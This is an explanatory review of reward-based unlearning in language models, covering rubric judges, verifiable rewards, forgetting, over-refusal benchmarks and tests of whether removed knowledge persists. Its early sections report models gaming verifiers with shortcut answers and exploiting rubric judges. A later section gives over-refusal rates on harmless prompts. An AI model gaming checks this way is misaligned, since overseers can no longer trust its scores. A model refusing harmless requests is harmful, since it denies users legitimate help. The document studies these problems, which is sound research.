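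One study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured quality with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. On science questions, the quality score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were removed at each step. On medical questions, the average score late in training was 30.1 percent with criteria removed and 28.2 percent without this change.

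Stopping the ordinary science run early would have helped more than removing half the criteria. That run peaked at 67.5 percent, compared with a late average of 57.4 percent when half the criteria were removed. But the training judge's score kept rising after the peak, so a developer would need another signal to know when to stop.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a second judge. They give the model the rubric while it writes an answer, then measure how much less probable that answer would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

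Randomly removing the Valencia judge's questions would be a mistake, because a leaking answer could earn full marks in any step that dropped the question about leaks. A developer would have to keep that question in every step and randomly remove only the others. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases and record when training begins to exploit them.

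### Fixed checks have loopholes too

Replacing the judge with a verifiable reward avoids errors of interpretation, but a program can enforce only what its author thought to check. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) shows this with logic puzzles about trains. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model should find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". But if the program checks only whether each train gets the right direction, the answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" also passes.

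GPT-5 took this kind of shortcut on 4 of 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5 nano on 368. None of the models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without verifiable rewards took any. But the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, took 13.

Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in the program used to check answers. One copy was trained with the original checker, and the other with a checker that renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a general rule still worked but a list of individual trains failed. With the original checker, the ordinary score and the score after renaming separated at around step 250 and were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10, by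 step 500. With the renaming checker, the two scores stayed almost equal. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one model size.

The fix worked because Helff and colleagues knew which loophole to close. To remove content, a developer might ask a second model to guess the forbidden fact from the answer, which could catch "the telekinetic schoolgirl" even though it contains no listed term. This would replace a fixed check with one that depends on a model's judgement. It would also take more compute because the extra model has to run throughout training, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out about similar additions.

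Researchers disagree about how much imperfect checks matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which training works despite wrongly accepted answers and any hacking comes from the original model, and another in which training amplifies the hacking. The Olmo experiment supports the second account for errors that a model can exploit in the same way on every task. An omission from a word list is such an error, because the same unlisted phrase passes every time.

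*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training may not be enough to tell whether the accepted answers are correct. It proposes checking a sample of answers independently and using the results to correct the training updates. In small simulated decision problems, this reduced reward hacking and increased the share of correct answers. For removal, the independent check would have to look for leaks of the targeted content that the reward misses, as well as refusals and false statements that it accepts.

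## How is general performance protected, and what is lost anyway?

Even when the reward has no loopholes, training on it changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. Developers add protections to limit the damage, but each covers only the prompts, texts or parameters they apply it to.

### Which prompts the KL penalty covers

The software computes the KL penalty only on the training prompts, so a low value guarantees little about other prompts, as with PURGE. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound like PURGE's for models trained on one task after another. The bound limits how much an old task's score can change, but calculating it requires the divergence on that task's prompts.

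Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in a row, ranging from medical images to financial charts, mostly with verifiable rewards. The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on these tasks, measured right after it learned each one and again after it had learned all five.

| Training | Right after each task | At the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% |
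| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The penalty reduced forgetting here, but it didn't consistently improve final accuracy across three model sizes. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), GRPO caused about as much forgetting with the penalty as without it, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

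Luo and colleagues' method, in the last row, records which parameters changed most during each task and penalises changing them again in later tasks. It has no parameters to protect during the first task, so it might help a developer who handles a series of removal requests, but it wouldn't help one who trains an ordinary model once to forget King.

### Mixing in ordinary text

A more direct protection is to keep training on what the model should remember. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), combined RLHF with ordinary text prediction:

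$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining text}}[\log\pi(z)]$$

The last term rewards the model for giving high probability to text $z$ from its original training data, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this reward. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the term was meant to repair losses on public language benchmarks. A developer using it for removal would have to filter pages about King out of this text, or the updates would teach the model the facts the reward penalises.

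In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to verifiable rewards. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning alone, its performance on a perception task dropped by 7 percent. Their method, RECAP, mixes in data from general tasks, and with it performance on the perception task rose by 2 percent.

RECAP also adjusts each objective's weight. It gives each objective a score $s$, which is high when the objective's loss is still falling or fluctuating, and sets the weight in proportion to $e^{s/T}$. At the default $T$ of 5, an objective with a score of 2 gets only 1.22 times the weight of one with a score of 1, so the mixed-in data may well matter more than the weighting.

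### Separate rewards and hard limits

A developer can also give the model a second reward for being helpful. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) scores safety on 1,000 harmful prompts and helpfulness on 1,000 harmless ones. The harmless prompts are meant to prevent needless refusals. This works only if someone can sort the prompts in advance.

If both rewards apply to the same answer, the developer has to choose their relative weight, usually by trial and error. *Safe RLHF* (2023) sets a limit on harm instead. People judge answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and two models learn to predict these judgements as a reward $r$ and a cost $c$. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training then solves

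$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]\le d$$

The software turns the limit $d$ into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises $r-\lambda(c-d)$. It alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a similar method for models that handle images, gives the rule for the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

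Here $J_C$ is a running estimate of how far the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.5 above the limit. The logarithm of $\lambda$ rises by 0.05, so $\lambda$ becomes 1.05. If the average cost were 0.5 below the limit, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.95.

The multiplier $\lambda$ reacts slowly once it is small, because the step is proportional to $\lambda$. At 0.01, the same excess raises it by only 0.05 percent. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) shows that the training loss also divides everything by $1+\lambda$, so when $\lambda$ is 3, helpfulness has a quarter of the weight and harm has three quarters.

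The limit applies to an average. If a model always leaks King's pseudonym on one question out of 50 and never on the others, its average leakage is 2 percent. A limit of 2 percent would allow this, even though anyone who found that question could always get the answer. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) therefore requires the probability of a refusal to exceed a threshold on each unsafe prompt, but it uses supervised training instead of a reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors to Safe RLHF, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

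### Training fewer parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. A matrix $W$ becomes $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction has about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. After training on programming instructions, the fully tuned model scored 0.414 on tests of earlier abilities, while the rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. After training on mathematical text instead, the scores were almost the same, at 0.613 for full fine-tuning and 0.616 for rank-256 LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but it can forget more when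 the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is high.

An adapter has fewer parameters to train, but its correction still applies to every prompt. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), models trained with plain LoRA lost a substantial amount of earlier ability, and a penalty on harmful changes recovered about 4 percentage points. Merging the parameters of two models is another possible remedy, but it did not reduce forgetting in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025).

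### Do a model's own answers disturb it less?

Reinforcement learning may itself help protect general performance, because it trains on answers the current model has just written (on-policy data), while supervised fine-tuning usually trains on answers from elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using the same prompts in mathematics, science and tool use. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a verifiable reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. For a fair comparison, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task and general performance.

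As a model learned a new task through GRPO, its scores on six tests of older abilities barely changed. With supervised training, it reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. They measured the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts and used it to predict forgetting. To test the idea with little compute, they trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any answer with the right parity as correct, and checked how well it still recognised clothing. KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71 percent in the language models.

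In the digit experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence. A network trained on those labels with ordinary supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels mattered more than the training algorithm.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training tends to settle on a solution close to the original model because it reweights answers the model already gives. With β at zero, a model that refused everything could still earn a perfect score, but training may reach a closer solution first. They prove that it does if any mixture of two available policies is also available, a condition that neural networks don't generally meet.

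Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. Their supervised data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their GRPO reward was verifiable. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
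| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

They also found a way to get most of the protection with less compute. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Using answers that the original model wrote only once wasn't enough.

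Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the apparent difference comes from poorly chosen settings. In their tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered supervised training's score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9.3 points on older abilities. They also repeated the general-knowledge experiment on Llama, where Chen and colleagues had seen a loss of 38.5 points, and found supervised settings that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss.

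Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but the model learned too little, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues reduced the batch size as well, which allows more updates in each pass. Their results show that supervised training can cause little forgetting, but not that the two methods are equally safe. Most of their comparisons are with an on-policy form of supervised training, not training with a reward, and the on-policy method worked across a wider range of learning rates. On bar exam questions, it also gained more (26.7 points compared with 23.3) and lost less (5.4 compared with 9.9).

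The finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training is more secure than the KL explanation for it. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured almost identical drift in two models, but one retained 83 percent of its earlier performance and the other 95 percent. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned more slowly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theory in which reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the model already has, while supervised training strengthens only those in the examples. But one of the paper's supervised models beat the reinforcement learning models on a hard science test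 outside the training data.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting in supervised training to tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. Excluding those tokens almost eliminated the forgetting. This explanation matters more for removal, because a warm start for removal can't avoid such tokens. If a model gives "Richard Bachman" a probability of 99 percent, any example that teaches it to say something else contradicts a confident prediction. This could help explain why most of RULE's loss of neighbour knowledge came from its supervised stage.

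All these experiments taught models something new, and none tried to remove a fact. When a model has to stop giving an answer it almost always gives, even the nearest solution can be far from the original model.

### Refusing harmless requests

Two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, test whether models needlessly refuse requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting too easy for the best models. OR-Bench is larger and covers ten sensitive categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a judge model to sort each response into a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal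 as failures.

The measured rate of refusing harmless prompts depends heavily on the benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) tested open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. After the paper's treatment, which changes the model's activations rather than its reward, one of the models still refused 6.8 percent of harmless prompts on PHTest, 27.9 percent on OR-Bench and 28.4 percent on FalseReject.

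Newer models still refuse harmless prompts. *DDOR* (2026) took OR-Bench prompts that models had refused and reworded them without changing the meaning much. After the whole prompt was rewritten, GPT-5 answered 56 percent of them and Qwen3 30B answered 72 percent. Many of these refusals must have depended on the wording rather than the request.

Some rewards directly discourage models from refusing legitimate requests, such as RULE's credit for answering boundary prompts and the helpfulness score in safe-completion training. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets two limits like those in Safe RLHF, one on the share of harmful requests the model helps with and one on the share of legitimate requests it refuses. It gives each limit its own multiplier and trains the model with GRPO.

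The limits work only if the scores are accurate. In one version, an open 4-billion-parameter model scored the answers and overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3 even though a separate judge found needless refusals in only 2 percent of answers. The trained model helped with 7.6 percent of held-out harmful requests, barely better than the 8.9 percent under standard GRPO. The paper's remedy is to calibrate the score that controls the multiplier. An equal error in every answer's score wouldn't change GRPO's advantages, but even a small one matters when the limit is only a few percent.

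XSTest and OR-Bench cover safety topics, so they may miss needless refusals caused by removing a person from the model. After removing King, for example, a developer should check that the model still answers which English king agreed to Magna Carta. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic way to build such tests. It takes harmless patterns from the answers a model was trained to forget, such as step-by-step instructions or phrases like "fill A with B", and uses them in requests about harmless topics. It then measures refusals and the quality of the answers.

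### Text by and about minority groups

Some losses fall mainly on particular groups of people. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested various methods of making models less toxic. The methods raised perplexity much more on text in African-American English than on text in English more typical of white Americans. They also raised it more on text that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The models' continuations of prompts in African-American English also got worse.

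This happened because, in the datasets that defined toxicity, the toxic label often coincided with African-American English or mentions of minorities. The methods therefore steered models away from both.

A reward based on a biased classifier would suppress harmless text in some dialects more than in others. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless sentences in standard English and 20 percent in African-American English. A strong reward would then suppress ten times as large a share of harmless sentences in African-American English. If that dialect made up 5 percent of the harmless test sentences, the average loss would be only 2.9 percent, which would hide the 20 percent loss in the dialect.

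Quark acknowledged the same risk a year later, but more recent removal work gives little evidence on whether the harm persists. RWKU's utility tests don't compare dialects or groups, so good results on them can't rule out this kind of loss.

### Fewer different answers

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers more alike. Phan and colleagues cite findings that it raises the share of problems a model solves in one attempt but lowers the share it solves when given several. For example, suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. On average, it solves 50 percent of them with one attempt and 99.6 percent with eight. If training makes it always solve 60 percent of the problems and never solve the rest, its score rises to 60 percent with one attempt but falls to 60 percent with eight.

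*EEPO* (2025) describes how policies drift towards giving almost the same answer every time, and adds that making them more random isn't enough to prevent it. A model trained to remove knowledge of Stephen King could therefore end up answering every question near that topic with the same stock paragraph about horror fiction. Quark's outputs lost about half their variety when the model was trained only on the best-scoring texts. A test that records one answer per prompt can't detect such a change.

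### Why an average can stay level

Suppose a multiple-choice test has 50 subjects of equal size and a model scores 70 percent on each. Training wipes out its knowledge of one subject, and its score there falls to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The overall average falls only to 69.1 percent. If each of the other subjects improves by 0.92 points, the average doesn't fall at all.

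Luo and colleagues' method lowered the model's score on RealWorldQA, which asks questions about photographs of everyday scenes, from 68.2 to 49.4. Large gains in mathematics and reading documents hid this loss in the average, which rose from 59.5 to 64.3 across the 11 benchmarks that were not part of the method's training. Luo and colleagues concluded from these tests that the method broadly preserved the model's earlier abilities.

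A test may also leave out the lost knowledge entirely. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) examined a model after hazardous biology knowledge had been removed by a method that doesn't use a reward function. Standard benchmarks showed only modest changes. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to find harmless prompts that the model now answered badly, and on these the quality score fell from 7.8 to 4.5. Because the search looked for failures, this drop doesn't measure performance on typical prompts, but it shows that standard tests can miss serious losses.

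The measured loss also depends on the format of the test. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss appeared when models had to write code, solve mathematics problems, follow instructions or respond to unsafe requests, while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU stayed fairly stable. A model can keep the knowledge needed to choose the right option but become worse at writing a usable answer.

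Running every test on every version of a model is expensive. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, were enough to pick the same training settings as their full set of nine. This works because broad losses tend to occur together. It wouldn't help a developer find a narrow loss, such as the cast of *The Shining*, so a removal experiment needs more specific measurements:

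| What to measure | Loss it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whole-answer KL on retain prompts | Changes outside the training prompts |
| Neighbour knowledge, topic by topic | Lost facts close to the target |
| Written answers as well as multiple choice | Loss of the ability to use what the model knows |
| Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble forget prompts | Needless refusals |
| Quality and refusals by dialect and by group mentioned | Harm to particular groups |
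| Several answers to each prompt | Loss of variety |
| Harmless prompts found by searching for failures | Gaps that no standard test covers |
| The largest loss on any test, over several training runs | Damage that averages or lucky runs hide |

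## Is the content gone, or does the model only stop saying it?

A model can pass every test of whether its answers reveal facts about Stephen King, keep its other abilities, and still store every fact it learned about him. A reward computed from answers can't rule this out, because a model that has lost the facts can give the same answers as one that still stores them.

### Two models with the same score

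Suppose two models both reply "I don't know" when someone asks for King's pseudonym. One never saw any text about King, while the other learned the name and then learned to withhold it. A reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer gives both models the maximum score. Once every sampled answer gets that score, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, even if the model still retains the name.

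The KL penalty makes withholding the likelier outcome. Among policies that earn the full reward, it favours the one closest to the original model, and an ignorant model would usually answer quite differently. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Answer | Original model | Original with leaks filtered out | Model that never learned the name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Richard Bachman | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
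| Richard Matheson | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Another wrong name | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| I don't know | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| KL from the original (nats) | 0 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Answering like the ignorant model raises the penalty by 1.4 nats and brings no extra reward. The penalty also depends only on the model's answers, so two models that answer identically receive the same penalty, even if only one has the name stored in its parameters.

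Some reward-trained models clearly kept content they had stopped producing. Quark still wrote more toxic text when given its worst reward label than when given its best, and a PURGE model identified Stephen King as the author of *The Stand*. RULE's stated aim is to make the model withhold content. Zhang and colleagues use refusal as the learning signal and contrast this with changing the model's internal representations.

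Zaradoukas and colleagues leave open whether PURGE removed the content or only stopped the model from producing it. They observe that existing benchmarks mainly measure whether knowledge appears in a model's answers, not whether the model still holds it.

Researchers also disagree about what to call these results. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks suppressing behaviour as the lowest of three levels, below weakening the knowledge and matching a model trained without the data. *Position* (2026) argues that only matching such a model should count as unlearning. Under this standard, a model may sometimes give the "forgotten" answer, because a model trained without the data could work it out from the remaining text.

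### Asking the same question many times

Many tests record only one answer per question, produced by always choosing the most probable next token. Balbastre and colleagues audited their models this way. If a model has a 2 percent chance of revealing King's pseudonym, this test will probably show no leak. But someone who samples 100 answers will see at least one leak with probability

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

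Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this idea into a measure. They give each answer a leakage score $S$ between 0 and 1 and define leak@k as the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

If every score is 0 or 1, this is the probability of at least one leak. To estimate it reliably, they generate 200 answers to each question and calculate what share of all possible sets of $k$ answers would include a leak. If $c$ of $n$ answers leak, the estimate is

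$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 leaks in 200 answers, the estimate for ten samples is 18.7 percent.

The tests used TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, and included a model retrained without the forgotten data. One method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to assign lower probability to given forbidden answers. BLUR-NPO is a later variant. The table shows the average percentage of questions for which at least one answer implied the truth.

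| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the data | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Method from *Leak@k* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

With 128 samples per question, the NPO model gave at least one correct answer to 74.5 percent of the questions. Most of these could be lucky guesses, because the retrained model, which was never trained on the data, did the same for 62 percent. A better measure is how far NPO moved the original model towards the retrained one. It closed 69 percent of that gap when measured with one answer per question but only 53 percent with 128, so repeated sampling did reveal leakage that single answers had hidden.

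A question from another benchmark, MUSE-News, shows how easy some of these guesses are. The question is about the new number of a bus to Hel, Poland, that used to be route 666. The NPO model's most probable answer was nonsense, but one of its 64 samples gave the correct number, 669, as did one of the retrained model's samples.

The score in the last row of the table is far below the retrained model's, which is too low by the standard that *Position* proposes. If a model still guesses but is almost never right, its parameters must contain some information about which answers to avoid.

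Leak rates also vary widely between questions, which the averages don't show. With NPO, about a quarter of the questions produced no leaks in 128 samples. If every question had NPO's average leak rate of 20.6 percent, each would almost certainly have produced at least one. The 2 percent calculation therefore applies to a single question, not to a benchmark average.

How much a model leaks depends on its sampling settings. Top-p restricts each choice to the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of $p$, and temperature controls randomness. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set both to 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose as they drew more samples. A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose these settings, but anyone who downloads the model can change them.

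None of the tested methods used a reward for sampled answers, and nobody seems to have published leak@k results for PURGE, RULE or similar models. Reward training might do fairly well, because it penalises leaks that appear in samples. The method in the last row similarly finds leaking samples during training and adds them to the forget set.

But the training signal weakens as leaks become rare. If 1 answer in 1,000 leaks, hardly any group of eight answers contains a leak, so training has little to correct. Someone who samples 128 answers would still have about a 12 percent chance of seeing at least one.

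### Looking inside the model

Repeated sampling can't detect knowledge that never affects the answer. A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer converts that state into a score for every token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number $c$ to every score changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{v_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{v_j+c}}=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

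If three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, adding 5 to each leaves their probabilities the same. The hidden state could therefore record a fact in a way that shifts every score equally. The fact would have no effect on the next token, but another program could still read it from the hidden state.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) builds a theorem on this point. The theorem assumes that the hidden state contains noise independent of the prompt, which conflicts with the paper's definition of the hidden state as completely determined by the prompt. The basic argument about equal shifts doesn't need that assumption. It shows that hidden knowledge is possible, but only an experiment can show that a particular model has it.

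A small decoder, called a probe, was trained on the hidden states at each layer using some of the forget questions, then tested on others. One question asked when the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 2004. A probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

A year is fairly easy to guess, so one example proves little. But the probes recovered substantial information across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. One method, RMU, had looked successful when earlier researchers used simple probes that only picked an option from a list, but a probe that wrote its own answers recovered much more information. Because a probe can sometimes infer an answer from the question, the most informative comparison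 is with the same probe on a model that never saw the data.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It breaks a model's activations into simpler features and tests whether restoring them brings back the removed information. Most of the approximate unlearning methods it examined had only suppressed the information.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a tiny network to show that a small change may be enough to hide content without deleting it. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. Suppose a unit outputs 1, 2 or 3 depending on which of three facts is present. If training subtracts 5 from the unit's input, it always outputs zero, but the weights that distinguish the three facts are intact. In the experiment, undoing one such subtraction partly exposed the hidden signal. The paper cautions that its results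 don't establish that language models behave the same way.

### Do passages about the target still look familiar?

RWKU's membership inference test uses only the model's loss on text, which is higher when the text is less familiar, so it doesn't require access to hidden states. PURGE barely raised the loss on passages about the target. The table shows the scores that Zaradoukas and colleagues report for Phi-3-Mini, including those for unrelated passages, which should not change when the model forgets the target.

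| Training | Passages about the target | Unrelated passages | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40.04 | 38.66 | 1.38 |
| Supervised refusal training | 40.02 | 38.64 | 1.38 |
| PURGE | 40.26 | 38.64 | 1.62 |
| NPO | 44.75 | 39.50 | 5.25 |

PURGE raised the difference by 0.24 and NPO by 3.87, about 16 times as much. In the follow-up study of graded rewards, a richer reward on answers also barely changed how familiar passages about the target looked. The total for those passages was 40.22 with the binary reward, 40.27 with the exponential reward and 40.28 with PageRank.

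We would expect this from the training, because PURGE scores the model's replies to questions and doesn't directly reward making an encyclopaedia article about King less predictable. Much of the loss also comes from ordinary grammar and vocabulary that any model can predict, so the loss might rise only modestly even in a model without the knowledge. RWKU has no retrained model to show how large the rise should be.

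A large rise doesn't prove deletion either. NPO had by far the highest score in the table, but in other experiments a little further training after NPO brought the knowledge back.

### When further training brings knowledge back

A model that has lost a fact should need to learn it again from scratch. If the fact returns after very little training, or after training on text that doesn't contain it, the model probably still held most of it. Researchers call this recovery "relearning".

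*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested whether further training brings removed content back, using the biology part of WMDP and a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 26 percent of the questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Brief further training on a small amount of the removed material raised this to 51 percent, and a larger amount raised it to 63 percent. With the paper's own protection added, accuracy after training on the larger amount was only 36 percent.

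In *Leak@k*, an NPO version of the same base model also scored 26 percent on these questions, and its score stayed flat however many answers the researchers sampled. When it had to write free answers, it produced gibberish. The relearning result suggests that much of the biology was still there, even though repeated sampling did not reveal it.

Relearning tests need a control, because further training on the removed material can also teach it from scratch. The best control is a model that never had the knowledge and receives the same training. If both models learn at the same speed, the unlearned model had no head start. Without that control, fast recovery suggests that the content was still there but doesn't prove it.

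*Do LLMs Really Forget?* also reports rapid recovery, after 75 training steps on a small part of the MUSE-News forget set. The paper's own method trains a model so that probes can't read the answers from its hidden states. After relearning, this model reproduced 61 percent less of the removed text than one trained with an earlier method designed to resist relearning. It scored only 19 percent lower on questions about facts, which suggests that facts are harder to remove than exact wording.

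Training on even harmless text can revive forgotten answers, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes largely to sentence structure. In its experiments on fictional authors, standard unlearning mostly suppressed the usual opening of an answer, such as "The author's full name is", and left the name largely intact. When the researchers supplied that opening, the model completed it with the forgotten name about 90 percent of the time. Training on harmless text with similarly structured sentences could also restore the opening.

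This result may not carry over to models trained with rewards. GRPO penalizes every token equally in an answer that leaks targeted content, which could suppress the answer's form as well as its facts. But *What Should LLMs Forget* found that RULE changed predictions most at the points where a fact was expected. This suggests that RULE affects facts more than form, although a large change in a prediction doesn't show that the fact is gone.

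The relearning tests described here covered methods such as NPO, and nobody seems to have published such a test for a model trained with a reward on its answers. Balbastre and colleagues say their results don't rule out relearning or extraction. The closest work may be *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains on preferences between texts and tests whether toxicity returns after further training or changes to the model's activations.

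The missing experiment would take fairly little work. Zaradoukas and colleagues have released their trained PURGE models, and TOFU provides a model that never saw the forgotten data. A researcher could apply PURGE to TOFU's original model, give the resulting model and the one that never saw the data the same further training, and compare how fast they learn the answers.

### When silence is enough

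*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, calls suppression a pragmatic alternative to deletion. Deletion often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of compute and may damage other abilities, and it is hard to guarantee that the content is completely gone. Suppression can instead act on the prompt, the hidden state or the final scores.

For abuse, developers often only want the model to stop writing it. That is enough to keep the chatbot's insults from hurting anyone, and the model can still use what it knows about hateful language for good purposes, such as recognising it in moderation work. The same is true of style and needless detail. For example, a developer who wants ChatGPT to stop putting goblins in its metaphors doesn't need it to forget what a goblin is.

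Suppression still has to work reliably in normal use. If each reply had a 0.1 percent chance of being abusive, a model that writes a million replies a day would produce about a thousand abusive ones. A developer should therefore measure the rate over many samples, even if it doesn't matter what remains inside the model.

Who controls the model also makes a difference. People who can only send prompts to a company's chatbot can't inspect its hidden states or retrain it, but anyone can do both once the company publishes the parameters.

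### What the law asks for personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the European Union the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, including that the organisation no longer needs the data, that it processed them unlawfully, or that the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal basis for the processing. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so a famous novelist might have a weaker claim than a private person. The article doesn't define erasure for a trained model.

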